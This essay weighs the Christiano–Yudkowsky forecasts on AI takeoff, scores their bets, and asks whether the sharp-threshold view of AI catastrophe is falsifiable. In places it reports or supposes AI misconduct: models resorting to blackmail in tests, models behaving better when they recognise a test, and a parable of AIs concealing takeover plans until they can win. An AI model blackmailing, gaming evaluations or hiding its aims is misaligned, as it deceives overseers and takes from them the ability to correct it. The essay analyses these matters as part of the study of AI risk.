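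That last point matters more for safety than the choice between the labels. A model that blackmails people because thrillers are full of blackmail has no alien motive, but it would still be dangerous if it were powerful. The human reading does suggest a remedy. Giving the model better characters to imitate helped in Anthropic's experiments. Even Hubinger, if he had to choose, would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection over what a median human would want.

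### Which results say something about stronger systems

The results most relevant to much stronger systems measure something that changes as capability grows. Chen and colleagues' remedies still worked on a model 4.7 times larger, which favours the gradualist view over that range. Models are getting better at recognising tests and at solving problems without written reasoning. This favours the sharp-threshold view, because both abilities make good behaviour harder to verify in more capable models. Experiments on how training carries over to new situations are less directly relevant. They show that teaching a model reasons can work better than teaching it answers, but the new situations were much closer to the training than control of the world would be.

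A score of zero percent on a blackmail test, the rarity of misconduct and the six incidents are mainly evidence about present models. So are the gains in controllability up to GPT-5, since people could still judge whether each model had done what they asked. *Returning to ARC* argues that even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI and training it not to seek power expect these methods to fail eventually, once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. Many methods also seem likely to fail at about the same time, so a developer that combines several may have less protection than the methods' separate test results suggest.

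## Bets and forecasts made in 2021 and how they turned out

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours in September 2021 looking for something to bet on. Christiano offered about ten quantities, including benchmark scores, wages and revenue from coding tools, and said Yudkowsky could name any other. Yudkowsky rarely found a number he wanted to bet against. He also expected existing trends to last a few more years, though he thought some would break upwards. He couldn't say which, just as he couldn't have picked out Go in 2015, so he would have needed to bet on a large collection of them. They ended up with one formal bet, several loose forecasts about money, and some guesses made in passing.

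### The mathematics olympiad

In November 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and an AI gold medal in 2024 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by 2024 at 1 percent, and soon afterwards at 2 percent. When someone pointed out that the probability on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 8 percent for 2025, Yudkowsky doubled it and said "at least 16%".

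Christiano first put the chance of a machine winning gold for 2025 below 4 percent. He then read ten past contest papers and found that four correct answers had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. Two of the papers looked possible for a machine and four more looked tough but possible, so he raised his estimate to 8 percent. He kept 4 percent for solving the contest's hardest problem, which he thought depended less on luck. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records both estimates and how he would change his mind.

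On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both models worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Commenters on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* at first disagreed about whether OpenAI's result met the terms, but one later reported that the prediction market on the bet had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

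| Forecast | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2024 | 1%, then 2% | Wouldn't be surprised | No, but an AI came within a point |
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | At least 16% | Yes |
| Hardest problem solved by 2025 | 4% | No figure | No, under Christiano's rule |
| Bronze or silver by 2025 | About 20% | No figure | Silver standard in 2024 |
| All six problems solved, if an AI won gold | About 20% | No figure | No, five |

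The usual way to score such a bet is to compare the probabilities that the two people gave to what happened. Yudkowsky gave 16 percent to an AI winning gold and Christiano gave 8 percent, so Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, so he would need seven or eight such results to make up for this loss. He would have lost 2 bits with his original forecast of 4 percent, but he raised it to 8 percent after checking the old papers.

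Christiano first recommended that readers update by one bit in Yudkowsky's favor. This would double the odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster, from even to two to one, for example. Christiano then withdrew the advice because neither man had studied the subject carefully. Both had also thought gold was unlikely, and a commenter who gave it 30 percent on little more than intuition did better than either.

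### The hardest problem

Under Christiano's rule, problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those two cases, problem 3 counted as the hardest. In 2025, problem 6 was a combinatorics question about covering a grid with tiles, and neither company's model solved it.

The 2024 result was closer. Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, one short of gold. They solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under the rule, and the systems didn't solve it. Christiano had said that he would rather choose the hardest problem after seeing the paper, but that it seemed better to commit to a procedure. If he had waited, he might well have chosen problem 6. The solution still wouldn't have counted under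 the contest's time limits, because the systems needed up to three days for some problems.

His 4 percent forecast held up, partly because of how he defined it. The AIs missed combinatorics problems in both years, which supports his intuition that the hardest problems, especially ad hoc ones, would be very difficult for machines. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so the two men's forecasts can't be compared on this question.

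### What the bet said about takeoff

Before the result, Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to 50, since it would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on slow, smooth scaling. That would change the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If his overall probability of gold was 8 percent, he must have given it about 13 percent in a world heading for a hard takeoff and 6 percent otherwise. Failure would then have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only to about 28 percent.

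He also said that he would move less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his own rule he should have ended up between 30 and 50 percent on a fast takeoff. According to a second-hand report, he now gives a slow takeoff only 40 percent, which suggests a larger move, but the report doesn't cover how much the olympiad contributed.

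Yet he thought the bet tested little of what he and Yudkowsky disagreed on. It tested his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and both men were optimistic about similar methods for theorem-proving. Few people had invested in the subject, so a surprise there wouldn't show that progress jumps in crowded fields, and it had too little economic value to test whether investors arrive early. He had used the same defence for EfficientZero, but here he gave it years before the result. The defence is hard to reconcile with a possible 20-point change in his probability of a hard takeoff, because if the bet barely tests whether progress is continuous, he needed some other reason to move so far.

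The result is mainly evidence about timing. It came earlier than Christiano expected, and he said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to 40 percent. But someone could expect an early gold medal without expecting a sharp threshold. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for reasons different from his, and guessed that most people working in deep learning would have put the probability above 16 percent.

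Progress toward gold looked fairly gradual. Christiano had thought that a serious attempt by a big laboratory had a reasonable chance of bronze, which might then motivate a larger effort to reach gold. DeepMind reached the silver standard in 2024, and two companies reached gold with identical scores a year later, so nobody leapt far ahead of the competition. Christiano had also guessed that Yudkowsky would give at least even odds that a gold-winning AI would solve all six problems, because Yudkowsky expected AI to jump right past the human level. Five correct answers would have earned Christiano log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.7 bits, if Yudkowsky had accepted that guess, but he never did.

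AI then moved quickly through the rest of the range of human ability. In September 2021, Christiano had said that AI would probably move slowly through this range on many tasks. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from first competence at a narrow task to surpassing the best humans, as he thought it had from chess to Go. In mathematics, AI began solving the famous open problems in large numbers about 15 months after the gold medals. This favours Yudkowsky only modestly, because Christiano had also said that such transitions would take years rather than decades. Both men can cite a shortening trend as support for their views, as Yudkowsky foresaw.

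### How much money went into AI

Christiano pictured Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research in the years before takeoff, with investment and revenue across the industry eventually reaching trillions. Yudkowsky said that his own model all but ruled this out. A week later, he said that once spending on a particular AGI project passed $50 billion, an outside observer should start to suspect that the world looked a little like Christiano's. At $10 trillion, he thought the spending might be about 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own.

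Investment has reached the lower part of that range. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The total is about $500 billion, much of it for AI data centres, up from just under $300 billion in 2025. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

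Yudkowsky's two figures let us roughly estimate how strong this evidence is. If the likelihood ratio is 1 at $50 billion and 20 at $10 trillion, and rises by the same factor with each doubling in between, it is about 3.7 at $500 billion. That is nearly 2 bits in Christiano's favour, more than Yudkowsky won on the olympiad. The estimate is loose, because Yudkowsky gave his figures off the cuff and Stargate's $500 billion was a plan rather than money spent. But the $50 billion figure fits his other statement that he would start to be surprised if AGI attracted more investment than a chip factory, since a large chip factory costs tens of billions.

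Revenue is much further from the forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's was $14 billion in February 2026. Their combined revenue would have to grow about thirtyfold to reach $1 trillion a year. As Christiano expected, people have invested largely in the hope of future profit.

All this supports a premise of the argument from crowded fields, but it isn't direct evidence that takeoff will be gradual, since the decisive system could still come from outside those fields. The way spending grew favours Christiano a little more. The three companies' planned spending for 2026 was about 1.7 times what they had spent the year before, far below the tenfold jump that would have moved him towards Yudkowsky.

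### Regulation and profits

Yudkowsky expected regulation to block most of AI's potential profits. He thought investment would rise rapidly only if AI produced huge profits in a way that officials couldn't effectively prohibit, as Bitcoin had. He didn't expect such profits from better aircraft, medicines or houses, because regulation accounts for most of their cost or forbids them. Cotra replied that AI could bring huge gains in businesses that face few such rules and don't deal directly with the public, such as software, computer hardware and shipping logistics.

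She was closer on where the money would go. The largest investments went into chips and data centres, and programming became one of the main uses of AI that companies paid for. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this, saying that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose something relatively unregulated, such as coding tools or artificial companions. So the success of coding tools doesn't refute what he said about housing and medicine. But he had also doubted Christiano's forecast partly because he thought regulation would hold back investment in AI, and it didn't hold back investment overall.

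Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would not set off a boom in the wider economy has held so far. World output grew by about 3 percent in 2025, with no sign of an AI boom. This doesn't help decide between his view and Christiano's, because Christiano hadn't forecast a boom by 2025.

### Coding tools

In 2021 the leading coding assistant was OpenAI's Codex, which Christiano thought was not yet useful. He guessed that its income would climb quickly to under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

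If income had reached $10 million in 2021, annual doubling would have brought it to $160 million in 2025. The market for such tools grew far faster. Anthropic said that Claude Code, its coding agent, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release. The company behind Cursor, another coding tool, announced the same rate that month. Together, the two were earning more than 12 times as much as Christiano's forecast implied. Growing from $10 million to $2 billion in four years requires income to double almost twice a year.

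Christiano was right that people would pay for weaker tools before stronger ones arrived. In July 2024, Microsoft's chief executive said that GitHub Copilot, originally built on Codex, was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. But Christiano was badly wrong about the rate of growth. Yudkowsky suggested that the argument should go to him, not Christiano, if income from Codex looked "jumpier" than a smooth exponential, but they never agreed on how to measure that. Income from Claude Code alone looks like a jump, while income across the whole market looks more like very steep growth. Christiano's error also does little to support Yudkowsky's view, since Yudkowsky had allowed for almost any outcome.

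### Nvidia's markup

Christiano also forecast that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies that stood to gain from AI, and agreed to use TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and others, as the comparison. He believed that Nvidia was selling its AI chips for about ten times what they cost to make, and that it couldn't keep doing so because competitors would catch up. He had lost a similar bet the year before, when his other chip shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia's rose 70 percent.

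He was right over the next year, as Nvidia's shares fell by about 40 percent and TSMC's by somewhat less, but very wrong after that. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares were worth about eight times as much as in September 2021, and TSMC's about two and a half times as much. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 65 percent in the year to January 2022 to 75 percent in the year to January 2025. There has been some movement away from Nvidia's chips. For example, Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's.

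Yudkowsky had remarked that Nvidia's lead and markup seemed inconsistent with Christiano's view of the world. His point has grown stronger since then, because Nvidia kept its position despite hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in its market, so heavy investment doesn't always erode a lead quickly. But a lead can last without having appeared suddenly, and Nvidia's customers could see this one for years. Yudkowsky also declined to make a forecast, although Christiano had warned him that anyone who didn't make a counter-prediction couldn't claim afterwards that events had proved him right. Christiano's forecast did worse than the market's, but by that rule Yudkowsky can't claim the result as a win for his own view.

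### Guesses about 2024

In November 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano for predictions about 2024. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have fully self-driving cars by then. If it didn't, he gave a 10 percent chance that its rival Waymo would operate in about half of the big US cities. That left a 60 percent chance of neither, which is what happened. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a driver to supervise it, and Waymo offered rides to the public in only a few cities. Yudkowsky had given no figures to compare with Christiano's.

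Christiano's median forecast was that machine translation would be about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as they could, and that Google would probably offer it free. Language models had arguably reached that standard by 2024. Yudkowsky had expected much the same, so the result doesn't favor either man's view.

### What nobody can score yet

Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff remains open by his own doubling test. A four-year doubling that began at the start of 2027 wouldn't be complete until the end of 2030. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that 10 percent growth clearly caused by AI would look to him like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, and growth like that hasn't happened yet.

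Yudkowsky also named some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a company spending $10 trillion on training a single model and ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year. Neither has happened, but this hardly counts against Christiano, who replied that he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model until after people had faced the alignment problem. In the September debate, Yudkowsky had said that if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could copy itself completely, including its mines, chips and solar panels, the world would clearly be developing as Christiano predicted. Christiano expected automated factories to build factories, but only after a four-year doubling had begun.

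Another open forecast concerns model architecture. Yudkowsky predicted that GPT-6 or something like it would contain at least one architectural change from GPT-3 that he would call major. He thought making GPT-3 larger would still leave it without a deep core of intelligence. Christiano thought more layers, perhaps with a different training objective, would be enough. OpenAI has since released models under the GPT-6 name, but the leading companies no longer publish enough design detail for outsiders to check the forecast. Much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, which changes what a model is trained to do and can leave its architecture unchanged. That fits Christiano's suggestion, but the companies could also have made a major architectural change without disclosing it.

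Christiano tried to turn the growth forecast into a bet that he and Yudkowsky could settle. He gave more than a 25 percent chance that the world economy would have four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent, clearly caused by automation, before 2045. Yudkowsky would win early if the world seemed likely to end before four such years could pass, for example if growth jumped from below 10 percent one year to 50 percent the next. Christiano admitted that these terms were unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky would find it very hard to collect before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

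## Whether the sharp-threshold view can be tested

Christiano couldn't find terms for a bet that Yudkowsky could collect on much before the end of the world. Critics think this reveals a fault in the sharp-threshold view itself. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before AI causes a disaster. By his account, several of them put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 percent unless the world pauses AI development, while he put it below 20. He argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to justify so much confidence should be able to make surprising predictions about the years before the end that others can check.

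Barnett and colleagues made this charge the title of their November 2025 essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, though they don't ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to each awkward result by saying that their theory was compatible with it all along. They compare this to theology and contrast it with belief in a flat Earth, which they say at least starts from observations.

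The same essay argues that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If the theory does predict this, then it makes a prediction about current systems, and the prediction is failing. A theory that fails a test isn't untestable. The word "unfalsifiable" mixes up at least four complaints:

1. No observation could ever count against the view.
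2. No observation could count against it before the end.
3. It predicts the same near-term events as the gradualist view.
4. Its holders revise it afterwards to fit whatever happened.

### Refuted by survivors

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in 1934 as a way to distinguish scientific claims from other kinds. The claim that all swans are white is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. Nobody could refute the claim that a black swan exists somewhere, because that would require searching everywhere. Popper didn't think unfalsifiable claims were false or meaningless.

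The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a falsifiable claim, which would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods and people survived. But if the claim is right, nobody would live to report the confirmation. Even a refutation might take years to establish, since an AI could wait that long before harming people.

The unconditional forecast that AI will one day kill everyone is more like the claim about the black swan, because a year without catastrophe can't refute it. Yudkowsky defends forecasts without dates in his 2024 parable about the Ponzi scheme. If someone is running blindly towards a cliff and you don't know how fast they will run, you can't say whether they will be dead in five seconds. The theory that they will fly and never die predicts that they will be alive then, but this doesn't make it more reasonable. He is right about that, but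 people already know what happens to those who run off cliffs. The example shows that a well-supported forecast doesn't need a date. It doesn't show whether the forecast about AI is well supported.

The parable also explains why useful evidence might run out before the end. It sketches five stages:

- The first AIs are too simple to consider wiping people out.
- The next ones sometimes talk openly about stupid plans to do so, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in its "Sydney" persona, and companies train them to stop.
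- Later AIs have more coherent goals, but training can still remove any bad ones they reveal.
- Smarter AIs know what their developers want to see, and show it to them.
- Finally, an AI calculates that it would win, and acts.

A character in the parable admits this is vastly oversimplified. But if it is roughly right, a model that never mentions taking over might be harmless, might have learned not to talk about it, or might be hiding its plans.

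Popper had a similar worry about the psychology of Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save a child. Adler's theory could explain both men by feelings of inferiority, since each needed to prove that he dared to act. The five stages are likewise compatible with both an AI that threatens people and one that is always kind.

The stages would be hard to defend, though, if researchers learned to read models' internal activity reliably and found that more capable models had fewer bad aims rather than better-hidden ones. So the complaint that nothing could count against the view before the end is largely right about evidence from a model's outward behaviour, but better tools for reading its internal activity could make it wrong.

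Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) raise a more general difficulty in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a formal model would need to include to help evaluate the arguments for it. Based on these requirements, they suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the processes behind such a risk, whether or not the risk is real. If so, scientists would also be unable to show that AI is safe.

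### Two theories that expect the same things

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Barnett that a theory can't be unfalsifiable on its own. He said that calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying it makes the same predictions as a rival, which makes the rival just as unfalsifiable. The likelihood ratio is then one, so nobody should change their mind. Kokotajlo thought it unfortunate for humanity that the two views make the same predictions until it is basically too late, but he saw no reason to count this against either view.

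How risky the sharp-threshold view's predictions were also depends on which rival view they are compared with. Many people once thought that AGI was impossible in their lifetimes, or that it would be a tool rather than an agent. Compared with them, Yudkowsky's side made plenty of risky predictions. Kokotajlo found it frustrating that people first denied that AGI was coming, then accepted it, but dismissed the rest of MIRI's forecast as unfalsifiable.

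Martin Randall, another commenter, objected that falsifiability is not symmetric. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he will never return, but a day without his return would refute neither that claim nor the claim that he will. Kokotajlo replied that people who expect a return presumably give it some chance of happening tomorrow, so each ordinary day counts slightly against them. That works only if they say how large the chance is. At 10 percent a year, for example, five years without a return would multiply the odds in their favour by about 0.59. Yudkowsky gives no date for superintelligence and doesn't expect the final disaster before somebody builds it, so years without a disaster are almost no evidence against his view.

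Randall then looked at MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, which predicted that an AI could earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis. He thought these predictions had aged very well but had never been falsifiable, since a charmless AI in 2025 wouldn't have shown that AI could never be charming. In November 2026, a researcher working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis. Such predictions can come true but can't fail by any particular date. MIRI deserves some credit for them because they weren't widely accepted in 2007, but a gradualist can accept all of them.

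Kokotajlo is right that identical predictions can't favour either theory, but a theory that permits more outcomes is also harder to refute. Late in their September 2021 debate, Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky thought someone could come out of nowhere with an AI that ended the world, but didn't expect anyone to do so with a hugely profitable one, because regulation and general sluggishness would get in the way of the profits. This removed most of the easy ways to test their views against each other. Christiano said he could accept a disagreement with no observable consequences yet, but that Yudkowsky then shouldn't claim that his worldview had made great predictions or its rival bad ones.

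So the record best supports the complaint that the two views share near-term predictions. This makes Barnett's question about confidence harder to answer. Moving from a 5 percent belief in catastrophe to 80 percent takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 76. If the ratio for observations so far is close to one, almost all of that increase has to come from theoretical arguments.

The sharp-threshold view could be tested, in principle. In one discussion, a critic argued that MIRI's researchers seemed to have grown more confident, so they must have seen something that their theory made more likely, and different events would have made them less confident. Another commenter replied that a mathematician can learn a theorem overnight without observing anything. But he also listed observations that had influenced him, mostly of other people reasoning badly about alignment, and predicted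 that there would still be no clear theory of alignment. People can check that prediction, though many gradualists would make it too.

### When a lack of evidence counts

Barnett and his co-authors' other main complaint is that the book offers almost no evidence. Max Harms of MIRI, answering a different critic, argued that a lack of proof is a fact about the available arguments, not about the idea. In his example, someone who thinks an idea is 1 percent likely and then hears a poor argument for it still disbelieves it, but because they started at 1 percent. A commenter disagreed, saying that if the leading experts write a whole book and their best evidence still looks weak, that is a reason to doubt them. Harms replied that this holds only if the theory implies that good evidence should be available by now, and that MIRI expects agreement to be hard to reach before AGI arrives. He accepted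 that one could fairly criticise a theory that had predicted that every AI the size of Claude would be obviously sociopathic.

How much the absence of openly murderous AIs counts against the sharp-threshold view depends on how likely the view made them to appear by now. Suppose, using invented figures, that they would have had a 1 percent chance of appearing by now if there were no danger. If the sharp-threshold view gave them a 90 percent chance, their absence cuts the odds in its favour to about a tenth of what they were. If it gave them a 5 percent chance, their absence reduces the odds by only about 4 percent. Barnett and colleagues assume something like the higher figure, while the five stages suggest a much lower one. Yudkowsky and Soares could have settled which figure to use by giving one in advance.

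Sharp-threshold researchers can't treat misconduct as support for their view and good behaviour as irrelevant. Yudkowsky explained why in a 2007 essay on "conservation of expected evidence". If you are 60 percent confident in a theory, and an observation with a 20 percent chance of occurring would raise your confidence to 70 percent, then not making that observation must lower it to 57.5 percent, because the probability-weighted average has to be 60. The book's supplement cites six kinds of misconduct as what the theory of alien drives predicts, so each time a model could have misbehaved and didn't, confidence in that theory should fall slightly. The book calls language models "noisy sources of evidence", which is consistent with this rule as long as the reduction isn't zero.

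### Revising a theory honestly

People can almost always save a theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption, so the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging theories by how they develop over time. He described a research programme as having a hard core that its supporters protect and a belt of assumptions that they are willing to change. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's physics to correctly predict that a comet would return around 1758. A programme is degenerating if the changes only explain what people already know.

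Yudkowsky's side has changed many of the secondary claims in its belt. In 2008 he expected AI to become powerful by rewriting itself, and critics say that he dismissed neural networks and underrated computing power. MIRI's early examples included machines that granted wishes so literally that the results were disastrous, whereas chatbots usually understand what users mean. The argument in the 2025 book no longer depends on AI improving itself rapidly. Yudkowsky's side has hardly changed its hard core, which is that powerful AI will have aims its makers didn't choose and that people get only one try.

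This gives the complaint about revision some support, but Yudkowsky has also admitted errors. He conceded the point over EfficientZero and said that arguing with Hanson had made him much too conservative about how soon AI would begin to generalise. Lakatos would ask whether the revised theory has predicted anything new. The best candidate is Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that a fairly weak AI would learn to avoid behaviour its operators could detect as bad, and that the operators would congratulate themselves on how good it was. Models that behave better when they recognise a test partly fit this prediction, though a model can do that without plotting.

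Kokotajlo thinks that talk of falsifiability is most useful for judging people, because fortune-tellers and pundits deliberately avoid predictions that could embarrass them. He thinks MIRI does better by this standard than the average intellectual but worse than some others who work on AI risk, and that he and Barnett both have more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo describes his views on AGI as similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. So a person can hold a related view and still make predictions that could prove wrong, which suggests that much of the difficulty in testing Yudkowsky's view comes from how he states it.

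### The same charge against gradualists

Yudkowsky made a similar complaint to Christiano in November 2021. He said that whenever he tried to name an event Christiano would have strong opinions about, Christiano answered that today's world was too different from the one he was forecasting.

In the argument over EfficientZero, Christiano said that his claims about crowded fields describe what typically happens, so one jump can't refute them. But he offered to bet on almost anything in machine learning, including benchmark scores, industrial robots, translation and which company would reach a goal first. Many such bets together would test his view even if no single one did. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he found it just as hard to name events that would test his own view.

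The charge is stronger against the gradualist claim that early failures will give people usable warnings. If an AI misbehaves and its developers fix it, gradualists can say that the process works. If it behaves well, they can take that as reassurance too. If people ignore a warning, gradualists can say that the next one might be clearer. Barnett and colleagues argue similarly that developers make AI safer by patching faults as they find them. Short of a catastrophe, only a serious fault that developers kept failing to patch would count against this, and the essay doesn't say how long they would have to fail.

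Some optimists do make predictions that evidence could contradict. One commenter predicted that language models would generalise roughly as a naive person would expect after seeing how they behaved in training, and that scoring their answers somewhat inaccurately would still produce the desired behaviour. After training on insecure code, one model began to praise the enslavement of humans. This counts against the first prediction because it surprised even the researchers who trained the model.

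### What each side has named

Both sides have named observations that would count against their own views.

| Observation | Who named it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A big AI application comes from a clever insight in an uncrowded field | Christiano | Coding tools, one of the biggest so far, came from a crowded one |
| Total spending on research, over all time, rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year | Christiano | No sign of a tenfold jump |
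| Human gatekeepers hold research back so much that AI never doubles the field's output | Christiano | Open |
| Experts on animals deny that human brains are much better at controlling bodies | Christiano | Open |
| AI clearly causes 10 percent annual growth in the world economy | Yudkowsky | Hasn't happened |
| AI attracts trillions of dollars in investment and revenue | Yudkowsky | Investment is approaching this, but revenue is far behind |
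| A company prepares to build a factory that can copy itself completely | Yudkowsky | Hasn't happened |
| AIs pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn | Soares | He never specified the levels |

Christiano made the first of these fairly precise. He ranked several fields from least to most crowded: learning Atari games with little data, language models in 2016, image recognition in 2014, language models in 2021, and image recognition in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to come from a field far more crowded than any of these. Even one exception would seriously challenge his view, and an exception close to transformative AI could falsify it.

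People could check the claim about animals without waiting for better AI. Christiano predicted that experts would say human brains are far better than other animals' brains at dexterity and movement. If they disagreed, he would be less sure that AGI will resemble other machine learning, though this alone wouldn't persuade him to expect a fast takeoff. Somebody else suggested using brain scans to test whether people use one general algorithm for all thinking. If they do, their scans should look similar during very different tasks. This test is only a rough idea, because scans could also look similar because every task takes attention.

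Yudkowsky's own entries mostly concern the economy. Christiano sought a test of the core of generality and asked whether graphs of a model's performance against its size would look distinctive when AI reached it. Yudkowsky said it would not terribly contradict his view if the decisive technology produced no big jump on existing tasks but generalised to less popular tasks and improved much faster on those. Christiano also asked whether Yudkowsky would be surprised if AI was a pretty big deal in ten years but there was still no AGI, and Yudkowsky called that outcome "mildly but not too surprising."

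Yudkowsky then asked what events before the end would look like his own view coming true. Christiano suggested that machine learning might run into obstacles before reaching human level, or that something people cared about might jump suddenly. Yudkowsky said that in some sad scenarios Christiano might declare him right six months before the end, but that he wasn't sure what he would do with the time. Christiano answered that he cared a lot about those six months.

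People have mostly tested parts of the sharp-threshold view. For instance, Hubinger lowered his estimate of the danger from learning to predict text after much larger models turned out well. He still worries about models trained on long real-world tasks, and results from those models could change his mind in either direction. But those results would not settle whether alignment has to fail once an AI can defeat its developers.

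Christiano's doubling test would settle how fast the economy takes off, because Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first. Only a superintelligence that leaves people alive would settle whether they survive, and by then the decision to build it has been made. If Yudkowsky's economic tests were all met, with the growth, the trillions and the self-copying factory, he would have to admit that Christiano had been right about the economy, but he said in 2021 that everyone would still die.
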